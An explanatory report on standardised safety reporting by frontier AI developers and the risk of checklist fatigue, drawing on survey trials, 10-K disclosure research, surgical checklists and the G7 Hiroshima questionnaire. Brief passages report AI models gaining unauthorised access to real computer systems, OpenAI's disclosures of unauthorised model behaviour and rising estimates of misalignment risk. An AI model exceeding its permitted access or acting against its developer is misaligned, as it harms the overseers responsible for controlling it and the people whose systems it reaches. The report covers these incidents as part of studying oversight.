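# Standardised safety reporting by frontier AI developers and checklist fatigue

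## What safety reports are, who asks for them and what checklist fatigue means

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. In their safety reports, they tell governments, investors, researchers and the public how they test those models, what dangers they find and what they do about them. Developers began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of this reporting into law. A reporting standard is a fixed set of questions or fields, with rules on who answers, when, and who reads the answers. Several standards are now in use at the same time, and the worry about checklist fatigue is that developers who face too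 many requests, or requests that are too long or too rigid, will answer fewer of them or answer with less care.

Requests for safety information can pile up around a single model release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of customers access to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, which it rated "Critical" under its own safety framework. Outsiders who want to know the basis for such a rating use different names for the same thing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its "Frontier AI Framework" under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and as the public summary of a "Safety & Security Framework" under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI also keeps an older Preparedness Framework, which overlaps with it and may define catastrophic risk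 differently. The results for a single model go into a "Model Report" for the EU and a "Transparency Report" for California, and OpenAI also publishes a system card at launch. Members of Congress and researchers who score companies send their own questions too. But because one framework document serves both legal regimes, OpenAI has less separate writing to do than the number of requesters suggests.

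### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks across its models. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with one. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (such as giving real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon) at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Readers can learn from a framework what the developer has undertaken to do, but not whether it did so or how dangerous any particular model is. Nobody could have learned from Anthropic's policy, for example, that the company had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. Anthropic disclosed this in October 2024 and lengthened the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026).

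The undertakings also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, the fifth version since late February. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework too. Anyone who compares a developer's conduct with its framework has to check which version applied at the time.

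A model report, which developers often call a system card or model card, describes one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Such a report can show which tests the developer ran and how it read the results, but not what the tests missed. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks because limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

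An internal-use risk report covers the risks of a model that the developer runs inside the company, including before any public release. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for treating internal use separately. Internal models often have access to training systems and to model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model). Outsiders examine them less. They are usually more capable than any model on sale, and staff may use variants without the usual safety filters.

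A recent example is Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026, which also covers released models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model that it has no plans to ship, and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from very low to low. A model report would not have disclosed the unreleased model, because model reports normally accompany a launch. The weakness of these documents is that they are hard to compare across developers. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, and Delaney and colleagues note that the laws leave developers wide discretion over the contents.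 Outsiders can still check such a report. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report and expected Anthropic to revise the public text afterwards.

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfigured test environment at a third party, which let models without cyber safeguards reach the internet. Incident reports give evidence of how safeguards failed in practice, while the other documents contain only predictions. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, so one with no incident reports may be safe or may not be looking for incidents. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of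 the US House of Representatives, pointed out that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

### Who asks

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the AI safety laws in California, New York and the EU back to frameworks that companies had written for themselves. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* suggests that investors may come to routinely expect reports and risk assessments when companies raise money. Researchers also score companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists each developer's progress alongside recommendations, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* prints each question with the developer's answer and the score.

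| Who asks | What they want | Must the developer answer? | Is the answer public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures (California, New York, the EU) | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, accounts of internal use | Yes, above the thresholds in each law | In part; some material goes only to the authorities |
| The G7 and the OECD | Answers to a common questionnaire | No | Yes |
| Investors | A report on a named risk, or a private conversation | Usually not | A report usually is; a private conversation is not |
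| Researchers who score companies | Evidence for a fixed list of indicators | No | Yes, with the scores |

### Why anyone wants a standard

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest public case for common reporting rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three senior scholars in September 2024 for advice on governing generative AI, and the group published the report in June 2025. It argues that developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. As a warning, it cites energy companies, which did not fully share their insights into climate effects with policymakers. A government needs the missing information when it buys AI systems, writes rules and decides where to spend a limited enforcement budget. Publication also puts pressure on developers. If rivals and customers can see who tests carefully, and someone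 independent has verified the claims, a developer that falls behind will attract scrutiny.

When disclosure was voluntary, developers shared this information unevenly. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose researchers scored 14 developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for the risks of the models, 34% for training data, 31% for the measures that reduce risk and 15% for effects after release. Readers could therefore learn more about what might go wrong than about what developers were doing to prevent it. The scores help explain why people wanted a standard, but they predate California's law and most of the documents described above, so they can't be used to judge what developers disclose now.

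Bommasani and colleagues respond to the objection about cost by arguing that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and that governments can lower the expense with a good reporting interface, fewer duplicate requests and a preference for information that someone can act on. They also advise California to look at rules elsewhere and harmonise with them where that makes sense. They are less worried about prescription as such. Building codes specify stair heights to the half inch and houses still get built, so they think detailed rules can work if each has a particular reason behind it. The comparison is a little generous to AI, which often has no equivalent of a stair height yet. Another objection is that companies could publish a great deal and change nothing, which some scholars call "transparency washing". Their answer is to plan in advance how readers will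 analyse the information and base decisions on it.

Developers also say they want common rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability. This is consistent with duplication being a burden, but a company can also favour harmonisation because it hopes for lighter rules.

### How to recognise checklist fatigue

Checklist fatigue is a drop in response rate, completeness or care caused by the number, length, rigidity or repetition of requests. A single thin report is not enough to tell whether it has occurred. To show a drop, an observer needs a baseline, such as the same developer's answers a year earlier. To show that the requests caused it, the observer needs a case where the load changed but the subject stayed the same. For example, if a developer describes its red-teaming (staged attacks on its own model)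 in full on a ten-question form but in one line on a hundred-question form, and nothing else changed, fatigue is a fair explanation.

The most obvious outcome is that a developer doesn't report at all, which anyone can count if there is a list of the developers who received the request. The next is that a developer reports but skips questions, either by leaving fields blank or by referring the reader to a document that does not contain the answer. Together, these outcomes make up low uptake, which can be measured by the share of developers asked who report and the share of questions they answer with substance.

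Boilerplate is harder to catch because every field is filled in, but with text so general that it would fit any company or any year. One test is to remove the company's name and see whether a reader can still tell whose report it is. Another is to compare this year's answer with last year's. Brookings lists a drift toward boilerplate among the open questions about California's law. Where the law requires an answer, developers can hardly leave it blank, so fatigue will most likely lead to boilerplate.

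A developer can also fill in everything the form requires and produce a report that nobody uses. Uptake then looks perfect, because the failure is on the readers' side. It shows only if someone checks whether regulators, researchers or customers ever cite the report, ask a follow-up question or decide anything differently. Length alone doesn't necessarily cause this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi, an unusually willing reader, complained about having another 186 pages to read every so often, but he also found almost all of the material new and was glad to have it.

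### Other reasons for a thin report

A developer may leave details out of a safety report because it does not want to disclose them. Charnock and colleagues say that, for internal models, figures on computing power could reveal research strategy, a list of uses could give competitors ideas, and details of safeguards could help someone evade them. A company that lets its models work with little human supervision may also be embarrassed to say so. A shorter form would not address these concerns, but a confidential channel might. So when a developer gives a regulator or an auditor details that it leaves out in public, this suggests that secrecy is the reason. Charnock and colleagues also consider the workload of repeating benchmark tests on internal models, but judge it unlikely to be too heavy because developers already report such tests when they release a model.

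Legal risk can affect how companies word their safety documents, because critics and prosecutors can measure conduct against a precise promise. Within a week of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated California's law. OpenAI denied it, and the dispute was over whether the company's own rules required extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk but no proven ability to work alone for long periods. In November 2026 the state of California sued OpenAI; ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general as citing 80 incidents. After that, company lawyers have good reason to prefer "may" to "will". OpenAI's governance framework already states that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which commits it to nothing. Caution about liability or haste could explain that wording,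 and the document alone doesn't show which. Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure to help companies, because one that can demonstrate good practice may face less liability. Legal risk could therefore either encourage or discourage clear disclosure.

Sometimes nobody knows how to answer a safety question. Citing proxy tests and expert judgement, OpenAI told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, but it has also admitted that it has no definitive way to assess that ability. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, endorses structured arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, but concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear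 power. Comparing companies is even harder. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of a common yardstick. Its chief scientist acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

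A gap left by missing science can look like a skipped question. In its governance framework, OpenAI sets out three tiers of risk, with examples, for cyber offence, for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, only a paragraph explaining that the approach is still exploratory. A scorer who counts empty fields would penalise this like any other omission. A shorter form should close the gap if fatigue is the cause. If the science is missing, the gap will remain, and other developers will probably have it too.

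The 2024 transparency scores illustrate how hard it is to separate the causes after the fact. Average scores on the same index ranged from 47% to 15% across subjects. A long list of indicators might have lowered all the averages, but it does not readily explain why effects after release scored lowest. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for part of that result: a developer that lets anyone download its model may have difficulty tracking how people use it.

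## Why long, rigid and repeated requests get weaker answers

At least five mechanisms could produce checklist fatigue, and they would have different effects and need different remedies. For example, shortening a form will do little if the problem is that three bodies ask for the same information on different dates.

### The mechanisms and their predictions

Answering a safety questionnaire at a large company takes several teams. The people who ran the tests know the results, the security team knows who can access the model weights, and lawyers want to approve the wording of both answers. Each new request means consulting them all again, even if it has only ten questions, and if two requests define "incident" differently, the company may have to count its incidents twice. If this coordination takes most of the effort, the number of requests and the inconsistencies between them should matter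 more than the number of questions. Answers would probably also arrive late, and developers with few staff would probably stop responding before larger ones do.

Some questions don't fit the company that has to answer them. For example, a developer that lets anyone download its model will answer a mandatory question about monthly users with padding. If poor fit causes weak answers, they should appear in the same fields and from the same kind of developer, whether the form is short or long. Rigid forms make the problem worse because they leave no room to explain why a question doesn't apply.

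Survey researchers use the word "satisficing" for giving the first answer that will pass instead of the best one available. The theory predicts that people take less care as the work goes on, and less still where nobody checks. Copying last year's text is a similar shortcut. That text was accepted, the lawyers have already cleared it, and changing a sentence may prompt questions. Repeating a statement is harmless if it is still true, but it is a sign of trouble if the facts have changed.

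The last mechanism is that reporting takes time away from other safety work. The people who can explain an evaluation are often the ones who would run the next one, so paperwork can delay tests or incident reviews even when the report itself is excellent. Counting the answered questions would not reveal these delays.

### Longer questionnaires

The best evidence on length comes from randomised trials. In *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, Edwards, Roberts and colleagues (2023) pooled 72 trials, with 84,954 people, in which researchers posted a shorter questionnaire to some people and a longer one to others. The shorter version raised the odds of a reply by 58% (odds ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.40 to 1.78). At that ratio, if 30% of people would have returned the longer form, about 40% would return the shorter one. The reviewers found only five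 trials of electronic questionnaires, with 12,325 people. The average odds ratio was similar, at 1.51, but the results differed so much between trials that the average is a poor guide to how much shortening any particular form would help.

These figures measure how often people returned questionnaires. The reviewers counted partly completed postal questionnaires as returned, so the trials don't show whether people took more care over the shorter ones. The definition of "shorter" also varied between trials, so nobody can derive a recommended number of questions from the result.

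People seem to react partly to the length they expect. Sandelin's *Effects of questionnaire length* (2022) reports that several studies of web surveys found no link between length and participation when the people invited didn't know how long the survey was, while others found that a longer stated time lowered the response rate. Galesic and Bosnjak's *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality* (2009), an experiment that varied the length announced to participants, was one of the studies that found this effect. But in one trial of 2,358 people that Edwards and colleagues include, those who expected to need 30 minutes were slightly more likely to answer than those who expected to need ten, though the difference could be chance. A company's staff can read the whole form before they start, so they resemble the people who knew the length.

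Galesic and Bosnjak also compared how carefully people answered questions near the start and near the end. According to Revilla and Hoehne's (2020) summary, people skipped late questions more often and wrote shorter answers to open ones, as satisficing predicts. However, shortening a very long form may not achieve much if it is still long. In Austria in 2021, researchers gave some people the full European Social Survey, which takes about 50 minutes, and others a 35-minute version. *Surely Shorter is Better?* reports that the shorter version had a significantly but only slightly higher response rate, and that there was no clear difference in data quality or the make-up of the sample.

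The subject of a questionnaire matters about as much as its length. Edwards and colleagues found that questionnaires more interesting or relevant to the recipient raised the odds of a postal reply by 73% (four trials) and of an electronic reply by 85% (one trial). They also report that a promise of confidentiality raised the odds of a reply by a third in a trial of 25,000 people. So a standard-setter who halves the form but keeps the irrelevant questions, or publishes answers that respondents would only give in private, may be addressing the smaller part of the problem.

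### One rule for companies that differ

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Since they can't decline, any fatigue has to show in the text. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed the reports of 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The number of words in sentences repeated verbatim elsewhere in the same report rose from 800 to nearly 3,300. Boilerplate roughly tripled, as did text carried over from the previous year.

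Their definitions are mechanical, so someone designing a reporting standard could borrow them. A sentence counted as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year. It counted as "sticky" if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. By these measures, 29% of the median report was boilerplate and 67% was sticky. Both tests would need adjusting for frontier developers, because a phrase shared by nine companies out of twelve may be the name of a law.

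To find the source of the growth, Dyer and colleagues used a statistical technique that sorts text into topics by which words tend to occur together. Three of the resulting 150 topics accounted for virtually all of the growth. The three topics matched three new requirements: to explain how the company values assets at market prices, to report on its internal financial controls, and to set out its risk factors in a separate section. The amount of text on each topic jumped in the years when its rule took effect. Changes in company size, complexity and exposure to lawsuits didn't explain the trend. A comparison group of companies outside the United States, which weren't subject to the SEC's rules on controls and risk factors, wrote almost nothing on either subject before or after those rules took effect.

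Some of the three rules produced worse text than others, and these differences are the most useful part of the study for anyone who has to write a question. When the risk-factor rule took effect in 2005, the riskiest companies added relatively little because they already described their risks voluntarily. The safest companies added a lot, and their additions were more generic and repetitive, with fewer hard numbers. The rule on internal controls had a similar effect on companies with little to report. The valuation rule worked better. Companies with many intangible assets, for whom it mattered most, added more than twice as much text as the others, and Dyer and colleagues think companies had more freedom to tailor their answers to what was material. Poor fit between the rule and the company explains this pattern better than length does, since every company in the sample filed an enormous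 document. A question that lets a company say briefly that an issue is minor should therefore get less padding than one that requires a full discussion from everyone.

Dyer and colleagues say they did not test whether readers learned less from the longer reports. Gregory Miller's *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”* (2017) advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study. Copied text can even help readers by making changes easier to notice. ThinkAdvisor's *Why you should read those boring 10-K filings* (2018) describes research by economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago, who found that changes in a report's wording strongly predicted later changes in the company's share price. The market hardly reacted when the reports came out. Even investors with money at stake were slow to find the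 information among tens of thousands of words. A standard can spare its readers that work by asking the developer to mark what has changed since last year.

### Surgical checklists, before and after compulsion

Surgery has the best-known case of a checklist that seemed to save lives when hospitals adopted it enthusiastically but did much less when a government pressed everyone to use it. The World Health Organization's list has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are technical, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics in the last hour. Others make people talk, such as having everyone in the room give their name and role.

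*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third. Every hospital had a local investigator in charge, support from its management and a full-time data collector. The researchers also visited each site, told staff where their care had been deficient, and let them translate the checklist and adapt it to their routine.

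Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report how often they used surgical safety checklists, starting in July 2010, and published each hospital's figures. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption in 101 hospitals and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

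| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Share of day surgery | About 10% | About 61% |
| Reason for adoption | Participation in a study, with local leaders and training | Public reporting of compliance |

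One explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the steps described. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations in every period after June 2010. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that such figures were doubted by Lucian Leape, the Harvard patient-safety expert who wrote the editorial accompanying the study. Urbach and colleagues cite a hospital in the Netherlands where, after the checklist became compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, but Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of this. Staff may well skip the list in the most desperate emergencies, when the patient is more likely to die anyway.

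The other explanation is that the checklist never worked as well as the first study suggested. Haynes and colleagues had no control group, and people often do better work when they know they are being studied. Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish it. When Urbach and colleagues wrote, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. Two of their findings also count against the explanation that staff merely ticked the boxes. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had used a special programme or training to introduce the checklist, though the province didn't require team training. And hospitals that adopted it early, which were presumably keener, did no better than those that adopted it late.

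A third view is that the early success came more from the teamwork around the list than from the items on it. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that outcomes in the eight hospitals improved even though staff did not follow every item. With the checklist in use, only 57% of patients received all six of the basic safety measures that Haynes and colleagues tracked, up from 34%.

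The Ontario data can't settle the dispute, because no independent observer recorded whether the teams talked to each other. Checklists may still have helped, since the result rules out a halving of deaths but is compatible with a fall of up to a fifth, and Ontario's mix of operations was much safer to begin with. Still, hospitals reported near-perfect compliance while patients did about as well as before. A regulator that judges a reporting standard by the share of boxes that companies say they have filled could likewise be satisfied without learning whether the standard works.

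### The argument that mandated disclosure fails its readers

Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, make the more radical argument that mandated disclosure rarely works, whether the subject is mortgages, medical consent or website terms. They set it out in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). Lawmakers must choose the right information to require, companies must present it properly, and recipients must read it, understand it and use it in a decision, all of which are difficult. Most people don't get past the reading, because each document contains too much information and they receive too many documents over a lifetime. A disclosure that might have helped on its own gets lost among the rest. Lawmakers keep adding more because a disclosure rule costs the public budget little and offends few people, and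 because requiring more disclosure seems the obvious fix when a rule fails.

The main reply is that disclosure can work even if ordinary readers ignore it. Richard Craswell, a law professor at Stanford, distinguishes in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) between rules that help buyers choose among existing products and rules that push sellers to improve them. A restaurant that must post its hygiene grade may clean its kitchen even if few diners read the grade. So a study showing that consumers don't understand a notice tests only part of what the notice can do. The effect on sellers still depends on somebody reacting to the disclosure, or on sellers expecting a reaction. Investors were slow to respond to reworded annual reports, which suggests that even motivated professionals can miss things.

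This argument is weaker for safety reports from frontier developers, because their readers include regulators, professional evaluators and staff at rival companies, who have reasons to read them and the training to follow them. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about accumulation applies to experts too. A regulator with a handful of technical staff and a dozen developers to supervise can receive more from the developers' lawyers than it has time to read. If that happens, the developers will notice that nobody asks about their answers.

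### How far the evidence applies to frontier developers

People in the questionnaire trials could ignore the request. Cochrane's *How can response to postal or web questionnaires be increased?*, a plain summary of the review, lists patients, doctors and university students among them. A developer that falls under California's or the EU's rules must report, and it employs people to make sure the form is submitted. If 95% of developers would answer a long compulsory form, a shorter one would raise this to about 97%, even if the odds ratio of 1.58 applied to them. That is a difference of less than one company among the twelve that METR counted with safety frameworks. Designers of compulsory forms should therefore expect length to affect how carefully developers answer far more than how many report. Voluntary requests are closer to the trials, though a company that declines one has usually decided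 to, whereas a patient may just have forgotten to reply.

Listed companies are a better comparison, since many are rich, all have lawyers, and the law obliges them to report. Their reports still filled up with boilerplate, so a frontier developer's money is no reason to expect careful answers. But a body that deals with only a dozen developers has one advantage over the SEC, which writes rules for thousands of companies and can't adjust them to each. It can find out which questions apply to each developer before it sends the form.

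The surgical studies apply least directly to safety reporting. A surgical checklist prompts a team to act at the bedside, while a report describes actions already taken, so the checklist's closest equivalent inside an AI company would be the sign-off before a model's release. Self-reported compliance figures, however, are weak evidence in both settings.

Individuals answering a survey have nobody to coordinate with, so the trials can't show how much work internal coordination adds. This burden should be greater for a company than for a patient, and companies that fill in overlapping sustainability questionnaires make the same complaint. The claim that reporting takes time away from safety work is also an inference. A rich developer can hire more report writers within weeks, but it can't so easily replace the few people who understand a particular evaluation. Measuring how much time those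 people lose would require records of their hours.

### Telling fatigue from a convenient complaint

A developer that complains about duplicate requests may be right about the burden and also welcome the excuse. The most direct way to test whether the burden weakens answers is to remove the duplicates. The body in charge lets developers respond to each duplicated question by citing their existing answer, and leaves the other questions unchanged. It then compares the answers to those other questions with the previous year's. If the burden was weakening them, they should become fuller and more specific, because the same staff have more time for them.

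A test of whether removing duplicate questions improves answers should compare only the questions that stay the same. If a developer answers 60 of 100 questions and 30 of the 40 blanks are duplicates, removing the duplicates raises its completion rate from 60% to 86% even though its answers haven't changed. A lawsuit or a new law in the same year could also change the answers. To guard against this, the body that sends the questions could remove the duplicates for half the developers in one year and for the rest in the next, and have readers grade the answers without knowing which group they came from. With about a dozen companies, the test would detect only a large effect.

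The 10-K study contains a rough precedent. Text on internal controls reached a median of 3,900 words in 2006. A new auditing standard then let auditors combine two reports they had previously had to write separately, and the median fell to about 2,100 words and stayed there. Dyer and colleagues found the same fall among companies that had never reported a weakness in their controls. The standard changed other things too, so the merger may not explain the whole fall. The fall suggests that companies will cut text when a rule stops requiring it twice, but nobody measured whether the remaining text was any better.

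Readers can also judge a developer's complaint about repeated questions without an experiment. A developer with a real duplication problem can name the questions that overlap and offer one answer that would serve for all of them, while one that mainly wants to say less tends to ask for the questions to be removed. If a company voluntarily publishes a long account of the tests its model passed but only one line on the safeguards that failed, the short account isn't due to a lack of people who can write.

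Changing the order of the questions can also help distinguish satisficing from reluctance, because satisficing depends on where a question appears in the form, while reluctance depends on its subject. A standard-setter can move the security questions from the end of the form to the beginning and see whether the answers improve. An improvement would be good evidence of fatigue. A lack of improvement would be weaker evidence against fatigue than in a survey of individuals, because a company may give the security questions to a team that never sees the rest of the form.

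## Choosing the reader and the scope: the G7's voluntary questionnaire

Even a short questionnaire is hard to answer if nobody has said who will read it. A developer writing for a regulator can describe how it guards its model weights, while one writing for the public has to leave most of that out. Designing a reporting standard therefore starts with naming a reader and a decision the report should help them make. The designer also has to choose whether each report covers a company, a model, the internal use of models, or an incident.

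### Who should receive what

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, sort safety information into three categories and name the recipients of each.

| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training runs, computing power, current and expected uses | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, incidents and near misses, dangerous capabilities | Governments, other developers, independent experts |
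| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, cases where internal procedures failed | Governments, other developers, independent experts |

Kolt and colleagues keep the first category from competitors because it is commercially sensitive. If someone misused a model, for example, other developers would learn what the person did with it but not how the company had trained it. For cybersecurity, only governments would learn where the training data centres are, while all three groups would see penetration test results. Some information is hard to place, such as a technique that makes a model behave as intended, which can be both a capability and a safeguard. They don't offer a precise rule for such cases.

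A government body that receives reports should be able to keep the information secure, understand it and act on it impartially, so a cybersecurity agency may be a better recipient for some reports than a general AI office. Other developers receive information only if they contribute their own, which gives them a reason to take part and prevents those that don't contribute from benefiting. The general public does not receive the information.

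Anthropic similarly shared information selectively in 2026. It gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and access to its researchers, so that METR could judge how fast the company's AI development was accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company "redacted a lot" from the public version. He thought the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, but accepted that omitting them made METR's work harder to check. Kolt and colleagues would have sent that kind of information to governments.

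The choice of unit limits what a reader can learn. A report on a company can explain who has the authority to stop a release, and it may stay accurate through several releases. A customer who wants to know whether a particular model leaks confidential data needs a report on that model. To judge whether a problem is getting worse, a reader of incident reports needs rates, which require a count of how much the models were used. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six cases. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the company wanted decisions about the future of AI development to draw on evidence that outsiders could examine. But the company warned that the cases did not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose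 AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

### Thirty-nine questions for nobody in particular

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework is a useful test of these choices because its designers left most of them to the companies. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That December, its ministers adopted a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In March 2024 they agreed to monitor how companies applied the code, and they asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, for help. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records that 20 organisations in ten countries took part in a pilot from July to September 2024. The OECD launched the finished questionnaire in February 2025.

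The voluntary questionnaire has seven sections: risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD publishes every report in full. The questionnaire's stated aims are to make companies' ways of reducing risk transparent and comparable, and to spread good practice. These aims don't specify who the reports are for or what decision they should inform.

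OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains 39 numbered questions, but many have several parts, and the total is about 60 if each "if so, how?" is counted separately. One question covers the measures a company uses to evaluate risk, whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and whether the company rewards them for it. The questions also overlap. The first question in the section on risk management is how the organisation addresses risks and vulnerabilities across the life of a system, and the last is almost the same. Questions about international technical standards appear in three sections.

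The form's questions also suit different readers. The same public form asks how a company stores its model weights and whether it supports the United Nations' development goals. A security specialist would want a precise answer to the first question, but a developer can't safely publish one. The OECD tells participants to leave out confidential information, so a shorter or clearer form would not have produced those details.

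The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that its staff check whether the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not score the answers or assess their substance, so a report can pass this check even if its answers are empty. Completeness is therefore a poor measure of uptake here.

### What the first reports contained

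The fullest study of the first cycle is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit. It draws on the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, a survey of the wider AI community and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and also donate to Brookings, which says its donors do not influence its findings.

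Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, but three had fewer than ten. OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea answered the same questions.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused more on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use. The rest combined these roles or took another approach. A reader comparing two companies on red-teaming may therefore find a general policy in one report and an account of a single model in the other.

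Longer reports were not necessarily more relevant. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. Its report was still 43 pages long, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, and only Microsoft's was longer.

About a third of the organisations linked extensively to outside documents, some to add detail and others instead of answering. About a third also referred back to their own earlier answers in the same report, as one would expect if the questions overlap.

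In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 36 of the 39 answers refer the reader to another page, usually a section of the company's Transparency Hub. Another answer, to a question about using incident reports, is just "yes". But Anthropic wrote out its answers on staff training and on telling users that they are talking to an AI.

A busy company might well answer with links when someone asks for information it has already published. The links also saved the public from reading the same text twice. But the OECD's record then depends on web pages that Anthropic can change or delete, so a reader in 2027 may not be able to find out what the company said in 2025. Bogen and colleagues want companies to answer inside the form, even if they copy text from elsewhere. A one-sentence answer with a link to a dated document would keep most of the benefit of a full answer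 with less copying.

Fatigue is only one possible explanation for the links. Bogen and colleagues found that larger companies with many published documents relied most on those documents, and suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may prefer to control what they disclose. Smaller organisations wrote more of their answers in full. That doesn't fit the idea that companies link because they are short of staff, but smaller organisations also have fewer documents to link to.

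Most organisations described their procedures without saying which ones they already used and which they were still planning or trying out, so a reader can't tell whether a safeguard exists. Each organisation knows the answer, so a field with the choices "in use", "on trial" and "planned" would add very little work. The reports also contained few numbers. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or results.

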